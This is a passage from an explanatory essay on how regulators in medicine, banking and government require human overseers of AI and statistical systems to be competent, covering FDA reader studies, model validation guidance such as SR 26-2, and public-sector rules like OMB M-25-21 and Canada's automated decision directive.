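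Conant, Toledano and colleagues (2019) published a study of this kind, *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, on iCAD's breast cancer software, which the FDA had cleared in December 2018. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that produces a stack of images through the breast. Twenty-four radiologists, 13 of them breast specialists, read 260 examinations, 65 of which contained cancer. Each radiologist read every case twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart.

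On average, readers using the software caught 85.0% of cancers (sensitivity), up from 77.0% without it, and cleared 69.6% of cancer-free cases (specificity), up from 62.7%. The area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate cancers from other cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.795 to 0.852. Reading time fell by about half.

This is good evidence that the software helps radiologists like these, at least in a laboratory setting, but much weaker evidence that it will help a particular radiologist at work. The average reader found about 50 of the 65 cancers without the software and 55 with it. The same average gain would result if 18 readers each found eight more cancers and the other six each found three fewer. A hospital relying on a radiologist like those six would find fewer cancers with the software, even though the study had succeeded.

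Clinical conditions also differ from those in the study. A quarter of the study's cases contained cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, where a reader may go days without seeing a cancer. The readers also knew that their answers would not affect any patient. This might have made them less careful, or they might have been more careful because researchers were marking their work.

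Readers can also improve overall while showing serious automation bias. If the software is right far more often than it is wrong, readers who follow it too readily will still do better on average. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists did badly on cases where the suggestion was wrong. A manufacturer could report readers' performance on such cases separately, which would better measure their competence as overseers than the overall average does.

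### Software that a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from US device regulation, depending partly on whether a health professional can check the software's advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA revised the document on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January.

Software has to meet four criteria to escape:

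1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

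The mammogram software fails the first criterion even if a radiologist can easily check its marks. The independent-review criterion matters for software that works from records and text.

The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the intended user and the patients, listing the information the software needs, and explaining in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the data. Developers may choose another approach if it enables independent review. Software built with machine learning can qualify.

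Two of the FDA's examples show how it decides whether software is a medical device. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for results in similar patients, and neither is for urgent decisions. The first ranks chemotherapy drugs. It gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking, so the FDA doesn't consider it a device. The second ranks treatments for depression but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so the FDA considers it a device.

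In another example, software that also counts as a device suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's written report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the doctor can't see which information the software used, which variables mattered most, or whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate.

Software whose advice the user cannot judge can still reach the market, but it loses the exemption, and the FDA can require the manufacturer to provide evidence about the product itself. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system is subject to the same duties whether or not its overseer can evaluate it.

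The FDA does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions can meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is therefore a device even if it gives a perfect explanation for its warnings. The agency also cites automation bias, since urgency leaves users less time to consider other information. This is one of the few cases where a regulator attaches a legal consequence to an overseer's lack of time. However, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

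The exemption's weak point is its assumption that the doctor can check the recommendation. In the chemotherapy example, the FDA describes the intended user as "expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. If the ranking rests on a dozen studies and the doctor needs 15 minutes for each, checking it would take three hours. An oncologist may already know most of the studies, so checking could take far less time. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends and makes possible, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". A developer can therefore qualify without showing that any doctor has caught a bad recommendation.

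As a result, the FDA may know least about how well users oversee the software that depends most on their judgement. A defender of the exemption could argue that doctors have always consulted textbooks and guidelines without the FDA testing whether they read them critically. That comparison is fair for a program that retrieves guidelines, but less convincing for one that ranks the options for an individual patient, because a tired doctor can easily accept the top-ranked option.

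### A device whose operator does not judge the result

Some devices don't rely on the user's clinical judgement. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes. It was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery take the photographs and are not expected to know whether the device's answer is right.

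*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and analysed 819 of them. The operators had no previous experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of standard training. Specialists at a reading centre supplied the reference diagnosis. The system detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest, against targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

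The operator still needs to be competent at taking a usable photograph. The FDA's conditions for this type of device require a training programme on acquiring good images and a human factors test of how that training affects users' performance. This ability is much easier to define and test than the ability to judge a diagnosis, because the test is whether the photograph is good enough to analyse.

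With this arrangement, nobody on site can catch a wrong diagnosis. At 87.2% sensitivity, the system misses about 13 of every 100 people with more than mild disease, who are then told to come back in a year. A patient with a false alarm is at least referred to a specialist, who can correct the error. Whether this is acceptable depends on the alternative. The device is probably a clear improvement for a patient who would otherwise have no eye examination. The arrangement is also more honest than requiring a nurse who can't read a retina to sign off each result.

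### How the AI Act applies to medical devices

In Europe, both the AI Act and medical device law will cover most medical AI. A device is high-risk under the AI Act if it is an AI system, or contains one as a safety component, and needs a notified body's assessment under device law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the great majority of AI-enabled devices need this assessment, and that only a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category.

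When the high-risk duties start to apply to devices in August 2028, a hospital using the mammogram software will be a deployer and will have to appoint competent overseers. The Medical Device Regulation does not place a direct EU duty of this kind on hospitals concerning their own staff. A European surgery using an autonomous retinal screening device would have the same duty, but it is less clear what its overseer should be competent to do. Since Article 14 requires oversight measures suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context, the sensible answer may be to check image quality, notice unusual runs of results and stop using the device if something looks wrong.

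The draft European standard on human oversight, EN 18229-1, could connect the two regimes. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technology organisation VDE, it will cover the content of the instructions for use, including competency requirements for the deployer's overseers. Device manufacturers already have to state particular qualifications in their instructions, so they could add the ability to recognise the software's errors.

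Manufacturers don't have to go through two wholly separate assessments. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement by the European association of notified bodies, points to a single integrated procedure covering both the AI Act and device law. The 2026 amendments also let the Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes the industry body's unsuccessful campaign to go further and have the high-risk requirements implemented only through device law.

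The industry may still get most of what it wanted. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the device regulations and moving them from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act would then apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, as Osborne Clarke explains. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments that largely retain the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Until a revision becomes law, the device regulations remain in Section A.

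The move would end hospitals' EU-level duty to assign competent overseers before that duty had ever applied, unless legislators put an equivalent one somewhere else. Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, only a few provisions apply to products in Section B, and Article 26, which contains the duty, is not among them. Team-NB argues that developers would face the same requirements either way, because the device regulations would then include the AI Act's requirements, but the hospital's duty is a requirement for deployers. National rules would remain, such as Germany's limits on who may use a device or the clinical safety officers that England's health service requires.

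In its September press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act through this reform. Its members test and certify products, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the gap in the hospital's duties exists regardless.

### Testable for the product, but not for the person

Device law comes much closer than Article 26 to setting a testable requirement. Usability tests and reader studies measure observable performance, such as whether users notice a failed image or find a cancer. The manufacturer defines success in advance, for each task in a usability test and usually as a statistical target in a reader study. The manufacturer normally runs or commissions the study, but the FDA or a notified body reviews the evidence. If the evidence isn't good enough, the product may not reach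 the market.

All of these requirements apply to the product. A reader who performs very poorly in a study lowers the average but can go back to work, and a radiologist who never took part can use the software as soon as the hospital installs it. For that radiologist, device law provides a stated qualification and perhaps a training course. It doesn't set a minimum catch rate, assign anyone to measure the radiologist's rate, or provide a procedure for withdrawing the software from someone who can't oversee it.

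A hospital could use the same method by asking its own radiologists to read a few dozen cases with known diagnoses, including some that the software gets wrong, and comparing their results with those of the readers in the manufacturer's study. The manufacturer already has suitable cases and knows where its software failed on them. The Medical Device Regulation doesn't require it to share those cases with hospitals, and the manufacturer might hesitate to show customers its product's mistakes.

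## Banks: expertise, independence and influence over models

Bank supervisors expect a bank to have people who can test the models it uses, including those it buys, whereas medical device law relies on tests that the manufacturer runs before a hospital buys the device. The main overseer in a bank is therefore a validator, who judges the model as a whole, rather than an employee who reviews its outputs one at a time.

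A loan officer may be unable to tell from individual loans that a model underestimates the risk of default. If the model estimates a 2% chance that a borrower will default within a year, and the officer approves the loan and the borrower defaults, the estimate may still be right, because about two in every hundred such borrowers should default. If the true figure were 3%, the officer could work for years without learning it. A bank with 10,000 of these loans would have 100 more defaults than it planned for, and only someone who looked at all the loans together could find the error.

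### Model risk

Bank supervisors use the term "model risk" for the harm that can come from relying on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, traced this risk to two causes. A model may contain errors, or a bank may misuse a sound model, for example by applying one built for home loans to credit cards. The Federal Reserve wrote the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

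On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a replacement, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The 2011 definition referred only to "adverse consequences", but its examples, such as financial losses and a damaged reputation, were also harms to the bank. Under either definition, if a model that predicts loan defaults turns away good borrowers, the problem is mainly that the bank loses their business. The validator's job under this guidance is to protect the bank, though discrimination law still protects the applicants.

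### Effective challenge

The agencies' main idea is "effective challenge", which SR 26-2 describes as critical analysis by "objective experts who evaluate model risk and effect appropriate changes". It requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change.

Suppose a bank's model for predicting loan defaults underestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people. A validator without expertise won't notice. An expert who reports to the head of lending may notice but keep quiet. An independent expert without influence will report the problem, but the head of lending will ignore it.

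The 2011 guidance named incentives, competence and influence, rather than expertise, independence and influence. Competence means much the same as expertise, but incentives differ from independence. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a later copy of the version the agency adopted in 2017, contains the fuller 2011 text. It connects incentives with separation from the model's developers, pay and corporate culture. For example, a validator in a separate department may be formally independent but have bad incentives because their bonus depends on the volume of lending. SR 26-2 still mentions misaligned incentives as a possible conflict of interest, but no longer mentions pay.

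The older text also warned banks against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A lending manager with a sales target, for example, will complain about a model that rejects too many applicants but not about one that approves too many. SR 26-2 mentions "constructive engagement" with users but drops this warning, which is a pity because it applies to most overseers who have targets to meet.

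| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Board of directors | Should ensure that model risk is within its tolerance | Not mentioned |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | Assesses it if the bank gives audit a role |
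| Main audience | All banks under the Federal Reserve, according to size and model use | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |

Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation also depends on the rigour of the review rather than the bank's organisational structure. *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook*, from the industry association ProSight, reports the view that outside validators can be acceptable if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners and developers. That is reasonable for a bank that can't hire its own specialists, although consultants who want their contracts renewed also have an incentive to be lenient.

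Influence may be the hardest condition to secure. According to *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, model risk executives find that appeals to governance and regulatory expectations rarely hold attention on their own. They do better when they talk to boards about efficiency and automation, for instance by offering faster validation. But a validator who has promised the board faster reviews will find it harder to delay a model.

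### Validating a default model

Validation has three components under both the old and the new guidance. All three require statistics, but they also require different kinds of judgement.

A check of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Suppose the developers fitted the default model to loans from 2015 to 2019, using income, debts, missed payments and the number of calls from the bank's collections department. The validator needs to know enough about lending to see three faults that the model's high accuracy on past loans would hide. The period contains no recession. The data cover only people the bank accepted, so estimates for the kind of applicant it refused are largely guesswork. The calls predict default extremely well because they start after a borrower has stopped paying, so they are useless for judging a new applicant.

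Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect 200 defaults. Suppose there are 260. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so 260 would be more than four standard deviations too high and the model would almost certainly be wrong.

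But a rise in unemployment affects many borrowers at once, so defaults are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the variance for *n* borrowers with default probability *p* is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With ρ at only 0.001, the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 46, and 260 defaults is 1.3 standard deviations above the expected number, which could happen in an ordinary bad year. The validator has to decide whether the model is wrong or the year was bad, often while a lending department that likes the model is blaming the economy.

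The validator must also choose the right measure of a model's performance. A model can rank borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest while underestimating the risk of all of them. Such a model would be good enough for choosing the 1,000 safest applicants, but a bank that used it to set interest rates would charge them too little.

In this case, outcomes take a year to arrive, so before the model's first use, the validator can only test it on past loans that the developers didn't use, preferably from a later period.

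Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still suits the bank's business. Suppose the bank launches a phone app that attracts younger applicants with short credit histories. Their defaults won't show up for months, but the change in applicants is visible immediately. The validator has to notice this change, judge whether it is large enough to matter, and persuade the lending department to restrict a profitable product before anyone has defaulted. In this case, the validator's standing in the bank probably matters more than statistical skill.

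### When the validator cannot fully understand the model

SR 26-2 accepts that validators sometimes cannot assess a model's theoretical construction. For some models, it treats interpretability measures or benchmarking as more practical ways to assess conceptual soundness.

Interpretability measures estimate how much each input affects the output. They might show that the default model depends heavily on the collections calls, but the validator must still recognise why that is a fault. Benchmarking compares the model with another one. If a simple statistical model and a complex one give different results for 400 of 10,000 past applicants, the validator can study those 400. Matching results are weaker evidence, because two models fitted to the same recession-free data can make the same mistake.

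Other fallbacks limit the damage from errors. When a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the people affected, and adding controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, the bank could use an unvalidated model for predicting loan defaults only on loans under $10,000 and check results weekly instead of quarterly.

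Banks often have an incomplete understanding of models from outside vendors, because the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. SR 26-2 still applies its principles to these models. The bank, or an outside party, should validate the product, develop an understanding of its design and development data, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. Even without the code, a validator can submit invented applications that differ only in income and see how the model's estimate changes. This shows whether the model behaves sensibly for those applications, but not whether the vendor fitted it to suitable data.

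With these fallbacks, the validator of a hidden model needs less skill in reading equations and more in designing tests. This adjustment is sensible and works well when the bank eventually learns whether the model's prediction was correct. But the bank usually doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects 500 good borrowers a year, the default figures will not show it. To detect such errors, the bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects, but it would lose money on some of them.

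### Force and reach

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although it may be relevant to smaller banks that use unusually many or unusually complex models, or whose activities go beyond traditional community banking. It sets no enforceable standards. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. The Federal Reserve's text omits "alone", but a footnote allows for action if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or in unsafe or unsound practices.

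A bank that appoints an unqualified validator faces no criticism for departing from the guidance. To criticize the appointment, an examiner would have to argue that it contributed to something unsafe, which is much easier after the bank has lost money.

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was also formally guidance, but its wording gave banks more reason to treat it as binding. It repeatedly states what banks "should" do, while SR 26-2 mostly describes what "sound practice involves".

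### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers traditional statistical models and other AI models.

The guidance covers a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, but not a language model that reads the applicant's documents and recommends approval, even though a validator would probably find the language model harder to evaluate. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for such tools through its own risk management.

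The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September an umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. By October, regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources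 Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

The most detailed federal response is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners dated 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for what most people call AI. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, and the OCC suggests matching controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

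The framework also gives more attention to people who oversee individual outputs. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, distinguishes a "human-in-the-loop", who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a "human-on-the-loop", who actively monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". "Practical ability" is a useful addition because it would exclude someone who can stop the system but can't tell when to do so. But the framework creates no enforceable standards, and it treats some principles of model risk management only as potentially "instructive" for generative AI.

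The advocacy group Better Markets has criticised the framework for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework does have a component on compliance, and Morrison Foerster note that banks' underlying legal obligations stay the same. The problem is still real, because a validator trained to predict losses may know little about discrimination. In April the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

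### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

Britain expects more of boards and puts more in writing. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

These firms should document the skills, experience, independence and seniority that each role requires. Validators need technical expertise and enough familiarity with the relevant line of business to give a critical opinion. Internal audit should verify that validators have this expertise and familiarity, along with the necessary standing and incentives. Firms must also satisfy themselves that vendor models have been validated to the same standard as their own.

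The Prudential Regulation Authority expects the board to challenge the outputs of the most material models and to understand their capabilities, limitations and the conditions under which they should work. For the default model, directors should at least know that its data don't cover a recession. They don't have to be able to discover this themselves, so they need a validator who can explain it to them.

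British supervisors also seem wary of relying on a person to approve individual outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. Under SS1/23, that accountability belongs to a named senior manager.

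Canada's equivalent, *Guideline E-23* from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI and machine-learning models. Firms asked OSFI to narrow its definition of a model, but it kept the definition "intentionally broad", whereas the US agencies later narrowed theirs. According to Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions*, senior management should keep the board informed about model risk and ensure that qualified people with the necessary skills are in place. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) adds that institutions must be able to give evidence that their resources are sufficient. The guideline also calls for multidisciplinary teams, including legal or ethics professionals where appropriate. Such teams might help with discrimination problems that a statistician would miss.

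The Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines on AI risk management for consultation in November 2025. The draft covered generative AI and AI agents, made boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk, and set expectations for institutions' capabilities and capacity.

### Principles or fixed qualifications

The US, UK and Canadian texts do not define expertise by a particular degree, licence or number of years' experience. A default model, a fraud detector and a model for pricing complex securities require different knowledge, so a single qualification covering all three would be either very demanding or very shallow. A fixed list of qualifications would also go out of date quickly. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that the agencies excluded generative AI because it changes too fast for any fixed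 framework. Examiners may not need new rules. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that they already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

The argument against principles is that they leave the bank to judge its own expert. A bank that wants a lenient validator can say a junior analyst has "appropriate expertise", and an examiner has no minimum standard for challenging that claim. Requiring a qualification would at least prevent the worst appointments. Principles also depend on supervisors being free to object when a bank applies them badly. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make supervisory criticism harder, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

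The argument for principles is a convincing reason not to require particular degrees or job titles, which are weak evidence of whether someone would spot the collections calls. It is a less convincing reason to set no minimum at all, because supervisors could let banks hire whomever they like and still ask them to show that their validators can find faults.

### How far effective challenge is testable

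Effective challenge is easier to observe than the "necessary competence" the AI Act requires. Validators write down their findings, and an examiner can check whether the bank then changed the model. But the number of changes is an unclear sign of a validator's competence, since one who requests none may be weak or may have received a good model.

Banks set performance thresholds for their models, and SR 26-2 suggests adjusting or rebuilding a model that persistently misses them, but no similar threshold applies to the person who validates a model. This is partly deliberate, because under its regulations the OCC intends to limit "numerical thresholds or other 'bright-lines'" when it describes expectations in guidance.

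Internal audit could assess the validators, though SR 26-2 lets the bank decide whether audit has a role. Britain is stricter: under SS1/23, auditors should verify the validators' expertise and standing. But an auditor who knows less about models than the validator may be able to check only the validator's qualifications and work history.

The weakest element is what happens when a bank or validator falls short. In the United States, a bank faces no criticism solely for failing to follow the guidance, and SR 26-2 has no procedure for removing a poor validator from important models.

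A bank could supply the missing elements itself. It could give each validator a loan-default model with five planted faults, such as the collections calls and the recession-free data, and require them to find four while raising no more than two baseless objections. An outside specialist would set and mark the exercise, and anyone who failed would work under supervision until they passed. To assess standing, which the exercise would not test, the bank could record each serious finding, who opposed it and whether the model changed.

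## Government use and purchasing of AI

A government can set requirements for overseers of AI through rules for its own agencies and contracts with suppliers. The rules can specify whom agencies must train and which decisions a person must make. The contracts can require suppliers to provide information, controls and training, but the agency still chooses the overseer.

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags claims as probably fraudulent, and an officer decides whether to stop the payments. The software treats a shared address as a sign of fraud, so it often flags people who live in the same homeless shelter. An officer who knows this can look up the address before stopping any payments, rather than taking several flagged claims from one building as good evidence of fraud.

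### The American rules on use

The main US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to government services.

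The memo presumes that AI for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact, even if an officer makes the final decision. An agency can avoid this classification by documenting that the AI's flag is not a principal basis for the decision, perhaps because officers rely on their own investigations. Agencies therefore have a reason to overstate their officers' independence from the AI.

Agencies must ensure that operators of high-impact AI receive "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that they can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The memo doesn't define operators, but the term probably includes the benefits officer. Training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it.

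The memo's mention of "assessment" goes further than Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, which mentions competence and training but no check on either. However, the memo doesn't explain what an assessment should cover, who should mark it or what counts as passing. A ten-question quiz at the end of the course might be enough, even if it had no questions about shared addresses.

A separate practice requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Where practicable, the AI must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. According to the memo, a person can't always approve an action first, for example when a safety mechanism has to respond immediately. People affected by AI-enabled decisions must, when appropriate, have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. An appeals officer needs to know about the shelter problem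 as much as the first officer does, but one who never uses the software may not count as an operator and may therefore not get the training.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI for it. There are two ways around this:

- **Waivers.** An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver each year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.
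- **Pilots.** A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

Training the benefits officers seems unlikely to increase risk, so an agency that wanted to waive that requirement would probably have to cite urgency, such as a surge in claims after a disaster. The pilot exemption is easier to use. An agency could try the software in one city before it had finished training the officers there, but residents wrongly flagged in the trial would still lose their payments.

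M-25-21 requires a chief AI officer to have "significant expertise in AI" and hold a post at or above a specified grade, but it sets no such minimum for operators. Agencies must complete an impact assessment before using high-impact AI, but the assessment has no required entry on operators' ability. It covers the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs, and includes an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk.

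M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public. A claimant can appeal the loss of a benefit but can't use the memo to demand a better-trained officer. OMB can ask agencies for their documentation, but it relies largely on their own account of how they train operators.

The minimum practices carried over from the Biden administration to the Trump administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

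### Canada's four levels

Canada's requirements increase with the likely effect of a decision. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department completes an online questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no effect, and any effect is usually brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have very high and often irreversible effects. The 2023 version of the directive set these requirements:

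| Level | Who decides | Training for employees | Who approves the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | The system may decide alone | None | No specified approval |
| II | The system may decide alone | Documentation on design and functionality | No specified approval |
| III | A person makes the final decision, and can intervene at specified points before it | Documentation and completed training courses | The department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant |
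| IV | As for Level III | Documentation, recurring courses and a means to verify completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

If the fraud software were at Level II, it could stop payments by itself, and the staff responsible for it would need only documentation. At Level III, an officer who had completed a course would have to make each final decision.

The Level IV verification rule is unusually strict about training, but completing a course does not show that an officer can catch an error. The rule still has some value because it stops a department from claiming credit for training that many of its officers did not complete.

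The 2023 rule may no longer apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024), a draft revision, drops verification and instead provides for role-based training at every level, which must recur and cover technical aspects of the system at Levels III and IV. The Secretariat's web page on the review, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date.

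The draft also requires departments to document human overrides and use them to identify problems. These records could reveal more about the officers than a list of completed courses, but only if the department knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software flags 1,000 claims and officers reject 20 of the flags. The officers may have judged every flag correctly if 20 were wrong, but they missed at least 180 errors if 200 were wrong. The department would have to recheck a sample of the flags that officers accepted to find out how many errors they missed.

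Canada is stricter than the United States in one respect. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. It also covers systems that only give an officer a score or summary, so a department can't avoid the directive by calling its software advisory. However, the directive does not apply to some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

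### New York's definition of meaningful review

New York State briefly had a law that required human reviewers of automated decisions to have understanding, training and authority. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), which the governor signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using or buying automated decision systems for certain purposes without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The purposes included delivering public assistance benefits and any function with a material impact on people's rights, safety or welfare.

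The reviewers had to be people who "understand the risks, limitations, and functionality of, and are trained to use" the system. They also needed authority to intervene or change the decision, including by approving, denying or modifying the system's recommendation. An officer who had taken the course but didn't know why the shelter's residents kept appearing would not have qualified, nor would one who knew why but had no power to release their payments. The definition didn't cover time or independence, and it included no measure of understanding.

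Before the agency used the system, at least one reviewer had to sign an impact assessment that included tests for accuracy and bias. The agency had to repeat the assessment at least every two years and stop using the system if the assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes. Reviewers may read an assessment more carefully if it will be published online with their names, but a signature doesn't prove that they understood the tests.

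These provisions never took effect. They were due to apply a year after the Act became law, but an amendment signed on 14 February 2025 removed the requirements for human review and impact assessments, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported. The amendment instead required agencies to publish lists of the automated tools they used in employment decisions, and the state to keep an inventory of its AI systems.

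In December 2025 the governor signed another New York State Senate bill, which restored meaningful human review. Two months later a further amendment repealed that part too, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history of the law by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. The protections for public employees' jobs survived each change and now extend to local government. The law therefore restricts agencies from replacing a benefits officer with software but no longer requires the officer to understand the software.

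### England's clinical safety officers

In England, two national standards for health IT require a clinical safety officer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. In its service standard, the NHS describes the officer as "a clinician with a current professional registration" who has training in clinical risk management and is accountable for clinical safety.

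For the mammogram software described earlier, the manufacturer's officer would keep a log of hazards, such as a radiologist overlooking an image that the software failed to process. The officer would judge how likely and serious this hazard was, record a safeguard such as an alert, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires the log to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. The hospital's officer would then consider local risks, such as the alert not appearing on the screens its radiologists use.

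This makes the officer a kind of validator. The definition is easy to apply because a buyer can look up a registration and ask for a training certificate. But it doesn't mention AI or statistics, and a nurse could qualify without being able to read a mammogram.

The hazard log may also list the radiologist as a safeguard because a human expert reviews every mark. The safety argument then depends on how often the radiologist rejects wrong marks, and the safety officer's qualifications are not evidence of that.

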